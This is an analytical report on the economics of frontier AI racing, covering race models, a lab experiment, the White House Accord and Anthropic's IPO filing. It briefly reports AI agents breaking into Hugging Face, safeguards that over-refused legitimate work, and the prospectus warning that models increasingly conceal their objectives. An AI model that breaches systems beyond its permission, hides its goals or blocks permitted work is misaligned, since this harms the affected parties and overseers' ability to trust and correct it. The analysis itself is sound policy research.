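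A government or a cloud supplier can influence a race through the price of computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked when a lower price would make AI safer. Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance (*Xₚ*) and safety (*Xₛ*):

*performance: p = B × Xₚ^β*

*safety: s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ*

Here *s* is the odds against a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is. The exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly safety and performance grow with computing, and *θ* sets how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

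Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and cheaper chips lead a developer to use four times as much computing for both performance and safety. Performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds against a disaster, but the higher performance makes the system harder to make safe. The odds against a disaster therefore rise by 41% if *θ* is 0.5 and fall by 29% if *θ* is 1.5. For identical developers, cheaper computing makes AI safer when *θ* is less than *α*/*β* and more dangerous when it is greater.

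Jensen and colleagues describe *θ* as the size of the safety tax. They suggest it could be low or negative in markets where only safe systems perform well, such as self-driving cars. But a negative *θ* means that spending on performance makes the system safer, not that spending on safety improves performance. In these equations, safety work never helps a developer win. Comparisons across many models can also fail to separate these two effects.

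Subsidies for a single developer have less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the developer can spend freely on safety without worrying about rivals, but a small subsidy can make the developer race harder. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes the race more dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues had to assume that safety grows with computing power in the same regular way as performance. They acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales, and cite the early studies by Askell, Bai and their colleagues, which measured benchmark scores rather than disasters. Models of this kind can also contradict one another. Emery-Xu, Trager and another colleague had earlier found that making capabilities public reduces risk except in extreme races, nearly the opposite of Armstrong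 and colleagues' result.

### Why labs hurry, and what the White House Accord changes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is that a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The second, the hazard externality, is that a lab that speeds up also makes a catastrophe more likely for its rivals but doesn't take their loss into account.

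In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower race is safer. Gan takes the starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period.

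| Situation | Computing spent on research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs, set to maximise their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if done before removing the hazard externality, and 39% if done after. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effect. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that chance is 25%.

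Gan acknowledges that these percentages are illustrative. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use exactly half of their computing for research, so the model can't test whether competition makes real labs use so much. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes labs use half. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though their questions were not about a race at full speed.

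In the model, if one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter as much as it would fall under the common rule. By the model's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before.

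The Accord could still make it easier for labs to adopt safety measures. In Gan's contest, only differences in arrival dates affect who wins. If audits delayed every lab by a month, each lab's chances would stay the same, but a lab that underwent the same audits alone would fall a month behind. This works only if all the important rivals take part and keep their promises, and foreign competitors have not signed. The model also can't show how well the audits would work.

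### What people did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a simple race between two companies to develop a technology. They recruited players online to represent the companies and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. There were at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had taken risks could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

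*chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafely*

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction that players facing a maximum risk of 90% would be more careful than those facing 60%, or their prediction that players' general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The difference between the 10% group and the others is uncertain, because the researchers added that group later and recruited over two-thirds of it from South Africa.

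Players had reason to play unsafe if their rival did, which helps explain why so many took a 90% risk. Against a rival who always played safe, always playing safe was worth 59 units on average, and always playing unsafe only 12. Against a rival who always played unsafe, playing safe meant losing the prize and was worth 5.4, while playing unsafe was worth 6.8.

The players' choices fit this. In the main analysis, the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. When the race was about even, players who had chosen safe development in the previous round had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if their rival had just played unsafe.

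The experiment provides weaker evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, than for the finding that people copy a rival's risks. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing unsafe development next. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Players who had just chosen unsafe development tended instead to take more risks when they were ahead. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

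The experiment provides evidence from real behaviour, but the players were strangers competing for a few pounds, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. Because safe development was always slower, the experiment can't show how people respond to a safety measure that also helps them win.

### Should researchers look for negative taxes?

Some people call safety measures that also improve performance "alignment windfalls". The race models support the advocates' argument that companies will adopt these measures. Adoption doesn't require a treaty or inspectors, and the measures spread even to companies that don't care about safety.

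One objection is that companies have the same reason to discover such methods themselves. If they would have found a method a year later anyway, a safety researcher who publishes it now makes AI safer for that year but also brings forward the gain in capability. Money might achieve more if spent on a safety measure that no company would pay for.

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that his work on it had been worthwhile and had probably sped up AI only a little. He thought companies would have developed something similar as it became more valuable to them, and that holding such methods back could lead to a more sudden jump in capability later. But he did not think all progress on RLHF was progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to judge the work by whether it addressed real alignment problems. If companies would have developed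 RLHF anyway, developing it early also did less for safety, which weakens the case for safety methods that improve capability.

Gan's model offers a rough way to weigh safety against speed. When labs race, saving a month adds 0.083 to the cumulative hazard, the model's running total of danger, which is 1.39 over the whole race. A method that brought every lab's arrival forward by a month would have to remove about 6% of the hazard to keep the overall risk unchanged. The figure is also about 6% if the starting risk is 25%. Nobody has measured how much RLHF speeds up research or how much danger it removes, so whether it meets this threshold is unknown.

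Another objection is that developers may use added safety to go faster, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Gan tested it in a model by raising the share of computing that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%. If the labs had kept spending half of their computing on capability research, the model's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to about 46%. But the labs raised that share to 75%, which left no computing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%.

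Making safety research more productive had a similar effect. Developers raced faster, which cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. In this model, risk compensation therefore weakens the case for safety work, but most of the benefit remains.

Risk compensation is hard to observe in real companies because nobody knows what they would have done without the safety measure. One possible example is Anthropic's early release of Fable 5 behind broad classifiers. The early release would count against the classifiers only if it was more dangerous than a later one would have been, and outsiders can't tell whether it was.

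### Two companies in September 2026

The race models predict that companies will loosen costly safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI made announcements at nearly the same time at the start of September, when both were preparing to go public, and only one of the announcements fits that prediction. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* compares the two.

Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos that intervened less often after customers complained about frequent refusals. It also responded to their complaints about prices and data storage. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It planned to release Astra widely but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop users' tasks.

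Anthropic's change shows that customer complaints can affect safeguards within about three months. It doesn't show that the company accepted more danger, since some of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier. Competition for customers alone doesn't easily explain OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI accepted a visible drawback just as Anthropic was reducing one. But OpenAI had to reassure governments after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so caution may have been in its commercial interest too.

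The contrast may also be partly due to timing. In June, Anthropic was the unusually strict company. By September it was correcting safeguards that had blocked too much, while OpenAI was introducing a model whose risks it was still learning about. Companies may often start strict and relax as they learn, and we can't tell from two announcements whether competition makes them relax too far.

### What Anthropic told investors

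Anthropic's share prospectus became public on October 26. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning isn't evidence that the company expects the event. The filing still shows which pressures Anthropic thinks investors should know about.

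Anthropic's IPO filing warns that the company's position on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The backlash had already begun. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since disagreed about whether the label was lawful.

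According to the filing, Nolan reports, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. A comparison of benchmark scores would not show any of these effects.

Developers also face pressure from rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, reads Anthropic's prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow development unless the whole industry does. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve AI themselves. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, yet this is how a lab in Gan's model would behave. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, because it was written to reassure investors.

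The effect of safeguards on sales is harder to see. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers this disappointing by the company's standards and lists storing Fable users' data, a safety measure, among the likely reasons. He also mentions unpopular Opus models, strong competition from Astra and possibly the time of year, so the revenue figure can't show how many customers the safeguards drove away.

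### What could move the balance

Customers pay for safety when they would suffer the harm themselves. A company that gives an AI agent access to its bank account has good reason to pay for an agent that resists prompt injection. The same company gains almost nothing from a classifier that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon, and it has to put up with the false refusals. So demand for reliable products should favour defences against hijacking and cheating more than defences against misuse. The complaints about Fable 5's refusals fit this pattern, but nobody seems to have measured how much more customers will pay for a safer model. Gan's model can't be used to estimate this, because the labs in it earn nothing from customers during the race.

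AI companies increasingly rely on their own models. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the company's own work. This gives developers a self-interested reason to fix misalignment they can detect. The incentive is weaker for problems that stay hidden, and the prospectus also warns that models are getting better at concealing their objectives.

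Liability can give companies a reason to prevent harm to other people by making them pay for it. Gan's figures give a rough idea of the possible effect. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% when each lab takes full account of the danger it adds, even though the labs still compete for the prize. Real liability would probably achieve less because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Courts would also have to establish which company caused the harm. Liability is therefore better suited to accidents that a company could survive and pay for than to the largest disasters.

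Common rules are the most direct answer when safety measures burden every company, because a company that follows the rules doesn't fall behind rivals that also follow them. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier model by Han and others in which a government can reduce risk by either taxing unsafe development or subsidising safe development. In that model, only the taxes could go too far and hold back useful innovation. Countries also compete, and each may under-regulate to protect its own companies.

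The same rules can burden companies unequally, since an audit that is a minor expense for a large company may be a serious one for a small company. Companies that meet to set standards may also face problems under competition law. Gan notes that lawyers have already raised this concern about the Accord.

A rule that limited speed would be harder to maintain than one that required audits. In Gan's model, each lab could improve its chances by secretly going faster than the pace that is best for the labs as a group. Someone would have to check how much computing each company uses for capability research, and that isn't part of the auditors' job under the Accord.
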